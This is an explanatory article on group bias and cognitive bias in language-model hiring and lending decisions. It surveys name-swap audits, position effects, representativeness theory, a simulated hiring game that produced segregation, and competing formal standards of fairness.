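# Bias against protected groups in language-model decisions, and its relation to cognitive bias

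## Two kinds of bias in a model's decisions

A large language model (LLM) is a program that replies to text with text. People use LLMs to write letters and answer questions, and organisations increasingly use them to judge people. LLMs already screen job applications and advise on financial decisions, as Lukk (2026) notes in *FairFund-Bench*, and institutions are considering them for lending, housing and welfare.

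A model's decision about an applicant can change for two kinds of bad reason, and researchers call both bias. The decision may change with the applicant's apparent race, sex, age or disability. It may also change with the order of the candidates, the wording of the question, or an earlier decision in the same prompt. A single hiring decision can contain both kinds of bias.

### How a model arrives at an answer

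An LLM is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple calculating units joined by connections. Each connection has a numerical strength, called a weight. Developers feed the network examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the output differs from the target. Programmers don't write rules for what the network should do with an applicant. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 experts, describes this method, called deep learning, and the stages in which developers apply it.

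Pretraining, the first large stage, adjusts the network's weights to predict what comes next in an immense body of text, much of it from the internet. The resulting base model captures grammar, facts, and regularities in how people write about one another, such as which first names tend to appear near which occupations.

A base model continues text and does not reliably follow instructions, so developers refine it in post-training. In supervised fine-tuning, they train it on chosen examples, such as instructions paired with good replies. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge the model's replies, and training adjusts the weights to make the kind of reply they liked more likely. Developers can use the same methods to discourage replies they consider discriminatory. A finished model's response to a name may therefore reflect both the original training text and the later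 feedback.

Given a prompt, the model calculates a probability for each possible next word or word fragment, selects one, adds it to the text and repeats. The calculation uses everything in the prompt, including the applicant's qualifications and name, the order of the candidates and the phrasing of the question. The network's basic design does not separate the relevant parts from the rest. Any tendency to disregard a name or a place in a list comes from training, which is imperfect.

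Employers usually use a model as part of a system, in which a developer has combined the model with other software, standing instructions and filters. ChatGPT, for example, is a system built around OpenAI's models. The same model can behave differently in two systems that present the question differently, so an audit of the model alone may not show how an employer's tool behaves.

### Deciding whom to interview

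In decision support, a model's output informs a choice for which a person or organisation remains responsible. In recruitment, the output may be a yes or no, a score, or a ranking of candidates. A recruiter may keep the final say, but Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) point out in *Can AI Judge You?* that a screening system can still influence which applications get attention and how candidates come across before anyone reviews them. In June 2026, a federal judge in California ruled that Workday, a maker of screening software, must face class-action claims that its algorithms discriminated against Black applicants, women and older workers.

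In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) instructed fourteen LLMs to act as a human-resources manager. Each model received a real US job posting and one fictitious applicant's education and work history, and had to answer yes or no to whether the applicant should go forward to a telephone interview. The researchers created the applicants in pairs that matched in education, work history, age and gender and differed only in name. One applicant in each pair had a distinctively Black name and the other had a distinctively White name.

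GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, gave the two applicants different answers in 1,396 of 24,024 pairs. The applicant with the White-sounding name got the interview in 953 of those pairs, and the applicant with the Black-sounding name got it in the other 443. The interview rate was therefore 2.12 percentage points higher for applicants with White-sounding names, a difference of 510 interviews across all pairs.

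This is an example of group bias, a systematic difference in how a model treats or describes people because of a protected characteristic. A protected characteristic is one on which the law forbids discrimination, such as race, sex, age or disability. A systematic difference need not appear in every case. In most pairs the name made no difference, and in 443 pairs the decision went the other way. The bias is therefore visible only in the total across all pairs, and a rejected applicant could not tell from her own answer whether she missed the interview because of her name.

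The definition also applies whichever group is disadvantaged. Every model in the panel from 2024 or later showed either no significant gap or a gap of at most 3.01 percentage points in favour of Black-sounding names. Gao and colleagues count a gap in this direction as a failure of equal treatment too. They suggest that changes in post-training explain the reversal. Their data are consistent with this explanation but cannot establish it, because the models also differ in size, developer and training text, and only one of the fourteen dates from 2023.

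When an employer asks a model which of two applicants is better qualified, the prompt has to list one of them first. In *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, Rozado (2026) asked 22 LLMs to make this choice for jobs in 70 occupations, with a woman's name on one résumé and a man's on the other. Rozado submitted each pair twice, swapping the names, so that neither sex had better résumés or was listed first more often. The models chose the woman in 56.9 per cent of decisions, which is a group bias. They chose the first applicant listed in 63.5 per cent, although the order carried no information about merit, and this preference was statistically significant in 21 of the 22 models.

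A model's preference for a place in a list is a position effect. Position effects are one kind of cognitive-bias effect, a shift in a model's decision that comes from how the case is presented and resembles a known human error of judgment. People, too, often give extra weight to what they see first. The resemblance is in the model's outputs, not its inner workings. Echterhoff, Liu and colleagues (2024) built a set of tests for such effects in *Cognitive Bias in Decision-Making with LLMs*. They state that language models do not possess cognition and refer only to patterns that "functionally resemble" human bias.

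Even as a description of outputs, the comparison with human bias is only partly accurate. *Fragile Preferences* (2025) found that in hiring comparisons, models tended to choose the first candidate when the candidates were strong and a later one when they were weak, a switch the researchers had not seen reported in people. Roy and colleagues tested four recent models on pairs in which one résumé was better than the other. All four picked the better résumé more often when it came second, and two picked it less than half the time when it came first. The favoured position therefore depends on the model, and perhaps on the applicants, so an employer cannot assume that it is the top of the list.

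### Who gets the job, and how the model describes people

Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues (2020), in *Language (Technology) is Power*, adopt a distinction from earlier work between allocational and representational harm, which most later audits have kept. Allocational harm arises when an automated system distributes resources or opportunities, such as credit or jobs, unfairly among social groups. Representational harm arises when a system portrays some groups less favourably than others, demeans them, or fails to recognise that they exist. A model can cause representational harm through what it writes about people, even if it makes no decision about them.

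In the interview case, the model's yes or no allocates an opportunity, so bias in that answer can cause allocational harm. If the employer also asks for a short summary of each applicant, and the model describes the women as supportive and the men as decisive despite identical work histories, that is a representational harm regardless of who gets the interview.

Researchers concerned about allocational harm, or unfairness in who receives what, have often measured stereotyped or demeaning attitudes instead. Blodgett and colleagues read 146 papers on bias in language technology. Thirty gave allocational harm as a motive, and only four proposed a technique for measuring or reducing it. Some measured stereotypes in the model and assumed that these would later affect résumé screening. Lukk observes that established fairness tests such as BBQ, BOLD and StereoSet still tend to focus on attitudes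 rather than allocation.

A score on such a test does not show whether an employer's screening tool rejects too many women. *Situated Data, Situated Systems* (2020) describes a plausible connection, in which representational harms make a system work worse for some groups and so deprive their members of resources or opportunities. But researchers have to check for this in the decisions themselves, so Roy and colleagues tested the associations a model makes with groups separately from its scores and shortlists. Blodgett and colleagues argue that researchers should treat representational harm as harmful in its own right, whether or not anyone loses a job because of it.

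### Two research traditions and one word

Researchers studied discrimination in hiring long before LLMs existed. In 2004, the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan reported answering job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with fictitious résumés. Those with White-sounding names received 50 per cent more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names. Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters later sent about 83,000 applications to 108 large US companies and still found a gap of 1.6 percentage points. Gao and colleagues copied their design but used a model instead of employers. Computing scholars were also studying bias by 1996, when Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum defined biased computer systems as those that "systematically and unfairly discriminate" against some people in favour of others.

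The psychology of judgment developed separately. From around 1970, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman studied how people estimate and choose under uncertainty. They found that people rely on heuristics, mental shortcuts that often work but produce predictable errors. People's estimates move towards a number they have just seen, even an irrelevant one (anchoring). Their choice between two medical programmes reverses when the same outcomes are described as deaths instead of lives saved (a framing effect). They also judge how likely something is by how typical it seems (representativeness). When told that a man called Steve is shy, withdrawn and helpful, they guess that he is a librarian and neglect how few librarians there are.

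Talboy and Fuller (2023), in *Challenging the appearance of machine intelligence*, complained that checks for bias had traditionally covered only protected characteristics. During 2023 they tested ChatGPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's Bard on a handful of these classic problems. All three models classified Steve as a librarian. In the first test, all three also chose a different medical programme when the wording changed from lives saved to deaths. In a second test five months later, Bard chose the same programme under both wordings. The anchoring problem produced wrong answers, but they were not clearly pulled towards the anchor.

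This is weak evidence about LLMs in general. Echterhoff and colleagues objected that one-off questions do not show whether the pattern generalises. The problems are also so famous that the training text probably included their standard human answers. Partly to avoid that difficulty, Echterhoff's group wrote thousands of new prompts about university admissions. They tested for anchoring and framing, and also asked whether a male or a female student was good at mathematics.

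By 2026, single experiments such as Rozado's were combining the two traditions. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) summarises another example, Vohra and Ravikiran's study of hiring, lending and medical triage. The applications differed only by name, and none of the 36 preplanned comparisons showed a difference that remained significant after statistical correction. Whether the model was asked to rate applicants or rank them had effects comparable to the demographic ones, so measurements of how a model treats a group depend partly on the form of the question.

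Experiments on the two kinds of bias have merged, but the word "bias" still has different meanings in different fields. Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues (2022) describe several of them in *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. In statistics, bias is error that consistently leans one way and so does not average out. US courts look for disparate treatment, a decision that treats someone worse because of a protected trait, or disparate impact, a neutral-looking practice that harms one group disproportionately. In psychology, a bias is a systematic error in human thought.

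Both kinds of bias are departures from a standard, but the standards differ. Blodgett and colleagues call the analysis of bias in language technology inherently normative, because researchers must say which behaviour is harmful, to whom and why, and must choose from more than one standard of fairness. Psychologists start from a norm of rational judgment, under which the same case should get the same answer however someone presents it. Not all of them regard departures from such norms as defects. Gerd Gigerenzer, for example, has long argued that quick heuristics help people decide well in complex or uncertain conditions. Researchers also disagree over whether stereotyping is a cognitive bias.

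A model can meet one of these standards and fail the other. If it always chose the first of two applicants, it would be inconsistent, because swapping them would change its choice, but it would pick women and men about equally often if the employer shuffled the list. A model that rejected every woman, however the applicants were ordered or the prompt was worded, would be perfectly consistent but biased against women.

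## Telling group bias from cognitive bias

When a model gives different answers to two versions of what looks like the same case, an auditor can start by asking whether the versions differ in the person's group or in how the prompt presents the case. The auditor can also ask which norm the change in answer violates.

If a model's answer changes when only the group signal changes (the name, pronoun or other detail that suggests a group), the model breaks the norm of equal treatment. If the answer changes when only the order, the wording or an irrelevant earlier number changes, the model breaks the norm of consistency. In either case, the model may also move away from the right answer, which breaks the norm of accuracy, but an auditor can check this only when the right answer is known.

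The question about norms is needed because a model's answer can change without breaking any norm. For example, a patient's sex should affect which illnesses a triage model considers. A rewording that adds a fact about an applicant should also affect the decision, because the two prompts describe different cases.

Suppose an employer asks a model to choose between résumé A and résumé B, and A is better. An auditor puts a woman's name on one résumé and a man's on the other, then submits the pair four times, so that A appears both first and second under each name. The table shows the choices five hypothetical models might make.

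| A first, woman's name | A first, man's name | A second, woman's name | A second, man's name | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | A | A | No norm broken |
| A | A | B | B | Position effect: the first résumé always wins |
| B | A | B | A | Group bias: the man always wins |
| A | A | B | A | Both: the better résumé loses only when it has a woman's name and comes second |
| B | B | B | B | Equal and consistent treatment, but the wrong choice |

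An auditor could easily miss the combined pattern in the fourth row. If A always came first, changing the names would make no difference and the model would appear unbiased. If A always had a man's name, changing the order would make no difference either. The model in the last row passes both tests, and only someone who knew that A was better would notice a problem.

A real model may answer the same prompt differently on two occasions, so four answers prove little and an auditor needs many pairs. Some changes also fall under both headings. For example, rewriting a cover letter in African American English changes the wording and signals the writer's race. If the job doesn't depend on dialect, the norm of equal treatment still applies, because the wording matters here as a sign of the group.

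The two questions identify what went wrong in a model's answers, but not necessarily why. A model might treat women worse because of an error of judgment about women. Echterhoff and colleagues, for example, tested for cognitive bias partly by checking whether a model considers male students better at mathematics. An exact account of how a stereotype could come from a mental shortcut helps explain how one bias can be both kinds at once.

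### How a small difference becomes a stereotype

Since the 1970s, economists have often explained stereotypes as statistical discrimination, in which an employer forms accurate beliefs about a group as a whole and applies them to its individual members. A sociological tradition treats stereotypes as false and derogatory generalisations that come from prejudice. *Stereotypes* (Bordalo, Coffman and colleagues, 2016) adopts a third view, from social psychology, that people exaggerate real differences between groups. It attributes the exaggeration to representativeness, the mental shortcut that leads people to guess that a shy man is a librarian.

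Their theory concerns someone who has to estimate how common various types are in a group G. A type might be an age bracket, a hair colour or a level of skill. The person has a comparison group in mind, written −G, and a type is representative of G if it is relatively more common there:

R(t) = P(t | G) / P(t | −G)

Here P(t | G) is the share of group G that belongs to type t. Representative types come to mind most easily, so they get too much weight in the estimate. Bordalo and colleagues consider several ways of assigning the weights, and one convenient version is

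believed share of t = P(t | G) × R(t)^θ / Σ [P(s | G) × R(s)^θ]

where the sum runs over all the types s, so that the believed shares add up to 1. The number θ sets the strength of the distortion. If it is zero, beliefs are accurate.

Suppose that 10 per cent of a group and 5 per cent of other people have some trait. Having the trait is twice as common in the group as among other people (0.10 / 0.05 = 2), and lacking it is slightly less common (0.90 / 0.95 ≈ 0.947). If θ is 1, each share of the group is multiplied by its ratio, which gives 0.10 × 2 = 0.20 for people with the trait and 0.90 × 0.947 ≈ 0.853 for people without it. Dividing 0.20 by the sum of these, 1.053, gives a believed share of 19 per cent, almost double the true 10 per cent.

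The same calculation distorts the other group's share in the opposite direction, giving a believed share of 2.4 per cent instead of 5. A real difference of 5 percentage points becomes a believed difference of nearly 17. The result also depends on the comparison group. If 20 per cent of that group had the trait, the believed share for the first group would fall to about 5 per cent, although the first group had not changed.

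Bordalo and colleagues tested this dependence in the laboratory with groups of everyday objects. They kept the target group the same but changed the comparison group so that some types in the target group became distinctive. Participants' estimates moved towards those types. In US survey data, they also found that people exaggerate the differences between Democrats and Republicans, especially on issues where some positions are more representative of one party.

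The theory explains why some stereotypes are very inaccurate even though they reflect a real difference. People think of Floridians as elderly because Florida differs most from the rest of the country in its share of people over 65, but only about 17 per cent of Floridians are that old. Bordalo and colleagues prove that if two groups rank the types in the same order, from most to least common, then for at least one group the most representative type is not the most common one. They see the same error in ethnic stereotypes about crime and terrorism, where people overlook that most members of every group are honest and peaceful.

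This theory is meant to explain only some stereotypes. If every type is equally common in both groups, every ratio is 1 and the theory predicts accurate beliefs, so it can't explain a stereotype that has no real difference behind it. Other shortcuts matter too, such as how easily people recall something they have often heard. The evidence of exaggeration is also mixed. Many studies have found beliefs about race and gender roughly accurate, while others have found that people exaggerate or underestimate real differences.

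Suppose the trait is leaving a job within a year, and an employer marks applicants down according to the rate it believes applies to their group. Accurate beliefs would shrink the gap from nearly 17 points to 5, but applicants would still lose marks because of their group. The employer would have corrected an error of judgment without treating applicants equally.

### Do language models exaggerate in the same way?

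Jeoung, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the Alignment of Large Language Models Through Representative Heuristics*, applied the theory to LLMs' beliefs about US political parties. They took ten questions from a long-running election survey, most of which ask people to place themselves on a seven-point scale, such as one from government to private health insurance. They averaged the answers of self-identified Democrats and Republicans separately to find where each party's supporters actually stood. They then asked six LLMs where each party stood, a question that human respondents had also answered.

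The researchers measured exaggeration with a number γ, defined by

predicted Republican average = (1 + γ) × actual Republican average − γ × actual Democratic average

A γ of zero means the prediction is accurate, and a positive γ means it places Republicans further from Democrats than they really are. If the true averages were 4.5 for Republicans and 3.5 for Democrats, a γ of 0.44 would put the predicted Republican average at 4.94, and a γ of 1.66 would put it at 6.16.

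Human respondents had an average γ of 0.44. All six models exaggerated more, with γ ranging from 0.59 for Llama3-8b to 1.66 for GPT-3.5 and Gemini. GPT-4's was 0.89. On a second questionnaire, about moral values such as loyalty and fairness, five of the six models again exaggerated, while Llama3-8b did the opposite, with a γ of −0.33. Four of the five exaggerated less than on the political questions, and Qwen2.5-72b exaggerated slightly more (0.90 against 0.76).

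Part of this exaggeration may arise because the survey respondents gave their own positions, while the models gave the position of the Democratic or Republican Party, which can be more extreme than that of its average supporter. This mismatch cannot explain why the models exaggerated more than people who answered the same question about the parties, but it means that a γ above zero does not measure only error.

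The models clearly exaggerated party differences, and representativeness is one plausible reason, but the evidence for that cause is weaker. Jeoung and colleagues checked whether predictions moved further when a party's most distinctive answers were more distinctive. The average effect was in the expected direction for most models, but GPT-4 and Llama2-70b showed a negative average for Republicans on the political questions. The results also varied from question to question, often by more than the average effect.

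One finding suggests that the exaggeration comes partly from poor judgment rather than missing knowledge. When the researchers explained the shortcut in the prompt, GPT-4's score on a separate measure of exaggerated representativeness fell from 115 to 27, compared with 18 for the survey respondents' own answers. But Llama3-8b's score rose from 11 to 17, so explaining the shortcut did not simply make every model more accurate.

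Party membership also differs from race and sex. US federal law does not generally forbid private employers from considering it, and developers have probably put less effort into training models to avoid political stereotypes than racial ones. The experiment supports the claim that an LLM can exaggerate a real group difference, but it would take a separate test to show whether a hiring model does so about women or Black applicants.

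### True statistics and unfair guesses

How a model should use an accurate belief about a group depends on what the user asks. If a user asks which of two groups has the higher average earnings, the model should answer from the statistics. But if a user describes two people and asks which of them is likely to earn more, a model that answers from the same statistics treats one of them according to a group average.

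A benchmark built from 19 US statistics, on subjects such as earnings, poverty and crime, separates these uses. Its factual questions are about which sex or race has the highest or lowest figure. Its other questions place the same subjects in everyday scenarios with randomly generated profiles of people, where a fair model's choice should not depend on sex or race. The researchers gave both kinds of question to six LLMs from 2024 or earlier, and to four image generators.

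The LLMs were good at the factual questions about gender, with scores from 84 to 97 out of 100, but poor at those about race, with scores from 40 to 55. In the scenarios, all six scored at least 96 for fairness. The researchers then tried to provoke three errors that psychologists have described in people:

- For representativeness, the prompt supplied statistics about the groups. The models picked the group with the highest figure in 66 to 70 per cent of gender cases, where an even split would be 50 per cent, and in 44 to 53 per cent of race cases, where it would be 25 per cent.
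- For attribution error, in which people explain behaviour by someone's character and neglect the circumstances, the prompt described recent news about a member of one group. The models picked that group in 54 to 57 per cent of gender cases and 35 to 44 per cent of race cases.
- For in-group bias, favouritism towards one's own group, the researchers assigned the model an identity. It linked good attributes to that identity in 51 to 55 per cent of gender cases and 29 to 35 per cent of race cases.

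Statistics therefore had the strongest effect. This fits the theory of representativeness, but it also fits the simpler explanation that a model tends to use numbers that look relevant. Naming the group with the highest figure correctly answers a question about statistics, but using that answer to choose between individuals may be a mistake.

The researchers also proved that a model cannot maximise factual accuracy and fairness on the same question. The reason lies in how the benchmark scores fairness. One part of the score is the entropy of the model's answers, a measure of how evenly they are spread over the groups. If one of four groups is the correct answer, a perfectly accurate model always names that group, and its answers have no spread. A model that names all four equally often has the greatest possible spread but is right only 25 per cent of the time. Between these extremes, a model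 that is right with probability a can have an entropy of at most

H(a) + (1 − a) × log₂ 3

where H(a) is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability a. The most even way to be wrong is to divide the errors equally among the other three groups. At 90 per cent accuracy, the formula gives 0.63 bits, less than a third of the maximum of 2.

The proof is correct, but it applies only to repeated answers to one question, so it doesn't show that a model must choose between knowing about groups and treating people fairly. GPT-4o averaged 75 on the factual questions and 97 for fairness in the scenarios because these were different questions and it answered them differently. The proof also doesn't imply that fair hiring requires worse hires. An employer with two résumés has evidence about the applicants themselves, which the random profiles largely lacked.

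A system with a group bias can also get a high fairness score, because the benchmark rewards producing the same mix of groups for every question, even if that mix is uneven or consistently leaves out a group. The image generator Midjourney had the least even results for both gender and race on the factual questions, but its overall fairness score was high because the mix barely changed from one subject to another.

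### Inventing a bias from experience

Bordalo's theory requires a real difference between groups to exaggerate. But *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that LLMs can develop a bias between groups that do not differ.

The researchers adapted a hiring game that psychologists had already run with human players. The model advises the mayor of an imaginary city and fills one job in each of 40 rounds. Each round has four applicants, one from each of the invented groups Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki. After each choice the model is told whether the hire succeeded, and its goal is to make as many successful hires as possible. The model is not told that every applicant has a 90 per cent chance of success in every job.

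The early results are therefore luck, but they influence the later choices. If the first doctor is a Tufa and does well, the model tends to choose another Tufa when the city needs a doctor. It then learns more about Tufa doctors and nothing about doctors from the other groups, who would have done just as well. Researchers call this a failure to balance exploitation, repeating what has worked, with exploration, trying alternatives to learn more. A bad early result can have a similar effect. Tech Brew's *AI has a big workplace bias problem*, a news report on the study, describes a model that learned of one unsuccessful doctor, then avoided hiring doctors from the same group and gave its members jobs as janitors.

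Wu and colleagues divided the jobs into four classes, according to how much warmth and competence people associate with them. Their stratification index measures how concentrated each group is in particular classes. It is 0 if every group is spread evenly over the four classes and 2 if each group works in only one. A group split equally between two classes would contribute 1. Assigning applicants at random gives about 0.25 rather than 0, because with only 40 hires, chance usually leaves the split somewhat uneven.

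Human players scored 0.84, while the leading models averaged 1.39, about 65 per cent higher. OpenAI's o3 reached 1.83, close to complete segregation. Qwen 2.5-72B came closest to the human score, at 0.89, when it wrote out its reasoning first. The team revised the study in July 2026. Tech Brew reports the same 65 per cent gap and lists GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash as the newest models tested. Newer and larger models generally segregated the groups more than their predecessors.

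The models might have had associations with the invented names, as they do with real ones. To check, Wu and colleagues measured how much each group's jobs varied from game to game. The jobs varied about as much for the models as for people, which suggests that most of the bias came from chance events in each game. Claude Sonnet 4 was a partial exception. When it answered without writing out its reasoning, its assignments varied less, so the names or some other fixed feature may have contributed to its bias.

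The models may not have made a mistake. When everyone has a 90 per cent chance of success, the city could not have improved its results by exploring instead of hiring only Tufa doctors. The policy treats the groups unequally, but it is not a bad way to pursue the goal the models received.

A second version of the game addresses this objection. Wu and colleagues gave each group one class of jobs in which it succeeded 90 per cent of the time, and others in which it succeeded 85, 80 or 75 per cent of the time. After 40 rounds, they asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash which group was best at a job from each class. The models were right 26.3 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. Hiring by their answers would succeed about 83 per cent of the time, compared with 90 per cent for the right answers. Playing 80 rounds instead of 40 did not help. In this version, the models violated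 the norm of accuracy and also treated groups differently.

Strong segregation also appeared when the models assigned refugees to cities and conscripts to military camps. With success rates of only 10 per cent, the models tried more alternatives and segregated less. But GPT-4o still segregated when the rates were more realistic, ranging from 6 to 87 per cent depending on the job. Its index was 0.82, or 0.60 if it reasoned first. Telling the models each refugee's age and education reduced the index by an average of 0.70, probably because these details gave them another way to explain the results. Most models then assigned refugees almost at random, though Gemini and Claude stayed at around 0.7.

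An ordinary recruitment tool may never meet these conditions. If it judges each application in a new prompt and receives no information about how earlier hires turned out, it has no early successes to repeat. The risk arises when a system keeps a record of past decisions and their results. An auditor who submits separate pairs of applications would not detect this bias, because it develops only after the system has built up such a record. Familiar fairness tests can even mislead, since models that scored better on one of them, BBQ, tended to segregate the invented groups more.

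### Unfair without an error, and odd without being wrong

Group bias and cognitive bias can overlap, but neither includes the other. A lender might know that 10 per cent of one group and 5 per cent of another fail to repay their loans, and charge every member of the first group a higher rate. This is statistical discrimination, and it breaks the norm of equal treatment. A test for cognitive bias would not detect it, because the lender uses accurate figures and gives the same answer however an application is worded.

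Group bias concerns how people are treated, and nine out of ten members of the first group pay more because of defaults that were not theirs. Some economists would still object to the word "bias" on the grounds that the lender is behaving rationally. But even an accurate group average can be a poor guide to an individual, and it may add little once the lender has the applicant's payment record. The policy can also affect the average. As Bordalo and colleagues note, the economist Kenneth Arrow showed in 1973 that statistical discrimination can change the characteristics of the groups themselves. For instance, if employers expect little of a group and reward its training less, its members have less reason to train.

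A model can acquire such a policy without estimating anything. If Gao and colleagues are right that post-training explains the slight preference for Black-sounding names in some newer models, that preference may be a learned rule for responding to certain names. In that case, correcting the model's beliefs about the applicants would not remove it.

A corresponding problem arises with cognitive bias, where an answer may depart from a textbook norm and still be sensible. The philosopher David Thorstad defends some models on these grounds in *Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models* (2024). He draws on the study of bounded rationality, which is about how people and machines with limited time and information ought to reason. Its supporters have long complained of a "bias bias" in psychology, a readiness to see errors where there are none.

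Thorstad re-examines three effects that researchers had reported as biases and argues that each can be seen as reasonable. Some models reason differently about conditional statements when they have background knowledge of the subject. Others appeared to rely too much on readily available examples when extracting drug interactions from text, or on code already in the prompt when writing a program. In the programming case, one could argue that programmers usually include code because it is relevant, so a model that stays close to it will often do what the programmer wants, even if this looks like anchoring in a test that uses misleading code.

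Thorstad accepts Talboy and Fuller's evidence of framing effects and considers these effects undesirable. He also says that nobody should ignore or play down models' poor record on fairness to marginalised groups. His optimism is about cognitive bias, where he thinks existing models may do better.

Three defensible cases give little reason for optimism about the rest. Talboy and Fuller count more than 180 documented cognitive biases in people, and Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, wrote 30,000 tests for 30 of them and ran them on 20 models. Each effect needs a separate argument about whether the information that influenced the model was relevant.

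In *Mimicry Without Understanding*, Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) gave ChatGPT-4o and Qwen reports of human behaviour that clearly revealed nothing about what people preferred. Across four studies, the models still leaned towards what other people had done. Following others is often reasonable, because their choices can reveal which option is better, but the models appear to copy human behaviour even when that reason is missing. The researchers add that models may learn to reproduce human biases from scientific papers about them.

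Thorstad's argument is still useful to an auditor because it rightly requires anyone alleging a cognitive bias to show that the model's response is unreasonable. A model might learn from an earlier applicant's score of 90 how generously this employer marks, and moving the next score towards it could then be sensible. That justification fails if the prompt states that the number was drawn at random. Being informative doesn't justify using a cue in the case of group bias, because equal treatment requires the employer to disregard an applicant's name even if it carries statistical information about them.

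## Choosing a standard of fairness

An employer who ignores applicants' names treats them equally in one sense, but may hire far more people from one group than another. People disagree about whether that is unfair. Researchers have written the competing standards as formulas so auditors can test for each one.

Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply to an employer, and 60 are qualified in the first group and 40 in the second. An LLM screening tool ignores names and never makes a mistake, so it selects only the 100 qualified people.

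### Four verdicts on one tool

The simplest standard is equal selection rates, which computer scientists also call demographic parity or statistical parity:

P(selected | group 1) = P(selected | group 2)

Here P(selected | group 1) is the share of the first group that the tool selects. The accurate tool fails, because it selects 60 per cent of one group and 40 per cent of the other. The impact ratio expresses the size of the difference:

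impact ratio = a group's selection rate / the highest selection rate of any group

The second group's selection rate divided by the first group's is 0.40 / 0.60, or 0.67. In 1978, US enforcement agencies adopted the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb under which a ratio below 0.8 suggests that a hiring practice may be discriminatory. To reach 0.8, the tool would have to select 48 people from the second group instead of 40.

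These measures take no account of who is qualified. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, object that an employer could equalise the rates by choosing qualified people from one group and unqualified people from the other. They propose equalized odds, which compares like with like:

P(selected | qualified, group 1) = P(selected | qualified, group 2)

P(selected | unqualified, group 1) = P(selected | unqualified, group 2)

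The accurate tool meets this standard because, in both groups, it selects every qualified person and no unqualified person. Equal opportunity, a looser standard, requires only that the tool select qualified people at the same rate in both groups.

Now suppose the employer makes the tool select 50 people from each group. The impact ratio rises to 1, but the tool has to leave out 10 qualified people from the first group and take 10 unqualified people from the second. Qualified applicants now have an 83 per cent chance of selection in the first group and a 100 per cent chance in the second, while unqualified applicants have no chance in the first and a 17 per cent chance in the second. The tool therefore no longer meets either condition of equalized odds.

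Some tools give scores instead of a yes or no. A tool is calibrated if its scores are accurate as probabilities within each group:

P(qualified | score = s, group) = s, for every score s and both groups

A scoring tool is calibrated if, for instance, 70 per cent of applicants with a score of 0.7 are qualified, whichever group they belong to. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) points out that if the same score meant different things for two groups, an employer would have a reason to treat people with that score differently depending on their group. An accurate tool is calibrated if it gives every qualified applicant a score of 1 and everyone else 0.

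The counterfactual test is about individual applications. It requires the same decision if only the applicant's group changed, and in audits of LLMs this usually means changing the name:

decision(application, name from group 1) = decision(application, name from group 2)

The accurate tool passes because it ignores names. The version that selects 50 from each group fails because it would have selected the 10 qualified people it left out if they had names from the other group.

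### Changing a name and changing a life

In *Counterfactual Fairness*, Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017) gave "if only the group changed" a more demanding meaning. They consider what would have happened if the same person had belonged to the other group all along, including any effect on her schooling and jobs, whereas swapping the name on a résumé leaves the rest of it unchanged.

To work this out, a researcher needs a causal model, a set of equations for how group membership and unobserved background factors produce each fact about a person. The calculation has three steps. The researcher first uses the applicant's real record to estimate her background factors, such as her motivation. The second step is to change the group in the equations, and the third is to recalculate her record and the tool's decision. The tool is counterfactually fair if

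P(decision if the group were a | record x, group a) = P(decision if the group were b | record x, group a)

for every possible decision, record and pair of groups.

Suppose fewer people in the second group are qualified because their schools were worse. Some of the 60 unqualified applicants would have been qualified if they had grown up in the first group. The accurate tool rejects them, so it fails this standard even though it passes the name-swap test and makes no errors. Kusner and colleagues accept that, by their definition, even a perfect forecast of who will repay a loan is unfair if group membership affects repayment, for example because prejudiced employers turn away members of one group. They propose basing decisions on factors that group membership does not cause.

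Another of their examples shows why removing the group from the data may not help. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and tend to prefer red cars. People of one race also tend to prefer red cars, but they drive no more aggressively than anyone else. An insurer that sets prices by colour alone overcharges people of that race, so its prices are not counterfactually fair. In a simple linear version of the example, the insurer can correct this by taking race into account as well as colour.

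The weakness of this standard is that its verdict depends on the causal model. No experiment can show what career a particular applicant would have had if they were of another race. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) points out that researchers must choose which alternative worlds to consider and how to judge their closeness to the real one. Two auditors who choose differently could reach opposite verdicts on the same decisions.

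The standards also differ in the data they need, as the table shows.

| Standard | What the auditor needs | Accurate tool | 50 from each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal selection rates | Each applicant's group and the decision | Fails, with a ratio of 0.67 | Passes |
| Equalized odds | Group, decision, and who was really qualified | Passes | Fails |
| Calibration | Group, score, and who was really qualified | Passes | Passes if the scores stay the same |
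| Name-swap test | Permission to submit altered applications | Passes | Fails |
| Kusner's standard | A causal model, and data to fit it | Depends on why the groups differ | Depends on why the groups differ |

### Why most audits of LLMs swap names

The name-swap test needs the least data. An auditor can invent the applicants, so nobody has to disclose their race, and can run the test without knowing who would have done well in the job. Employers rarely know this themselves, because they see only how the people they hired perform.

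Swapping names also makes small differences easier to detect, because real applicants from two groups differ in qualifications. Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *The Complexities of Auditing Large Language Models* describes how Prasanna Tambe and colleagues found impact ratios too imprecise to support strong conclusions. When they then changed only the names and pronouns in résumés and interview transcripts, they could measure differences of a few percentage points in 11 LLMs.

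Convenience has probably influenced what researchers count as bias. In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks for language models and found that 32 treated any difference between groups as a fault. One reason they give is that it is easy to change the group and compare the outputs.

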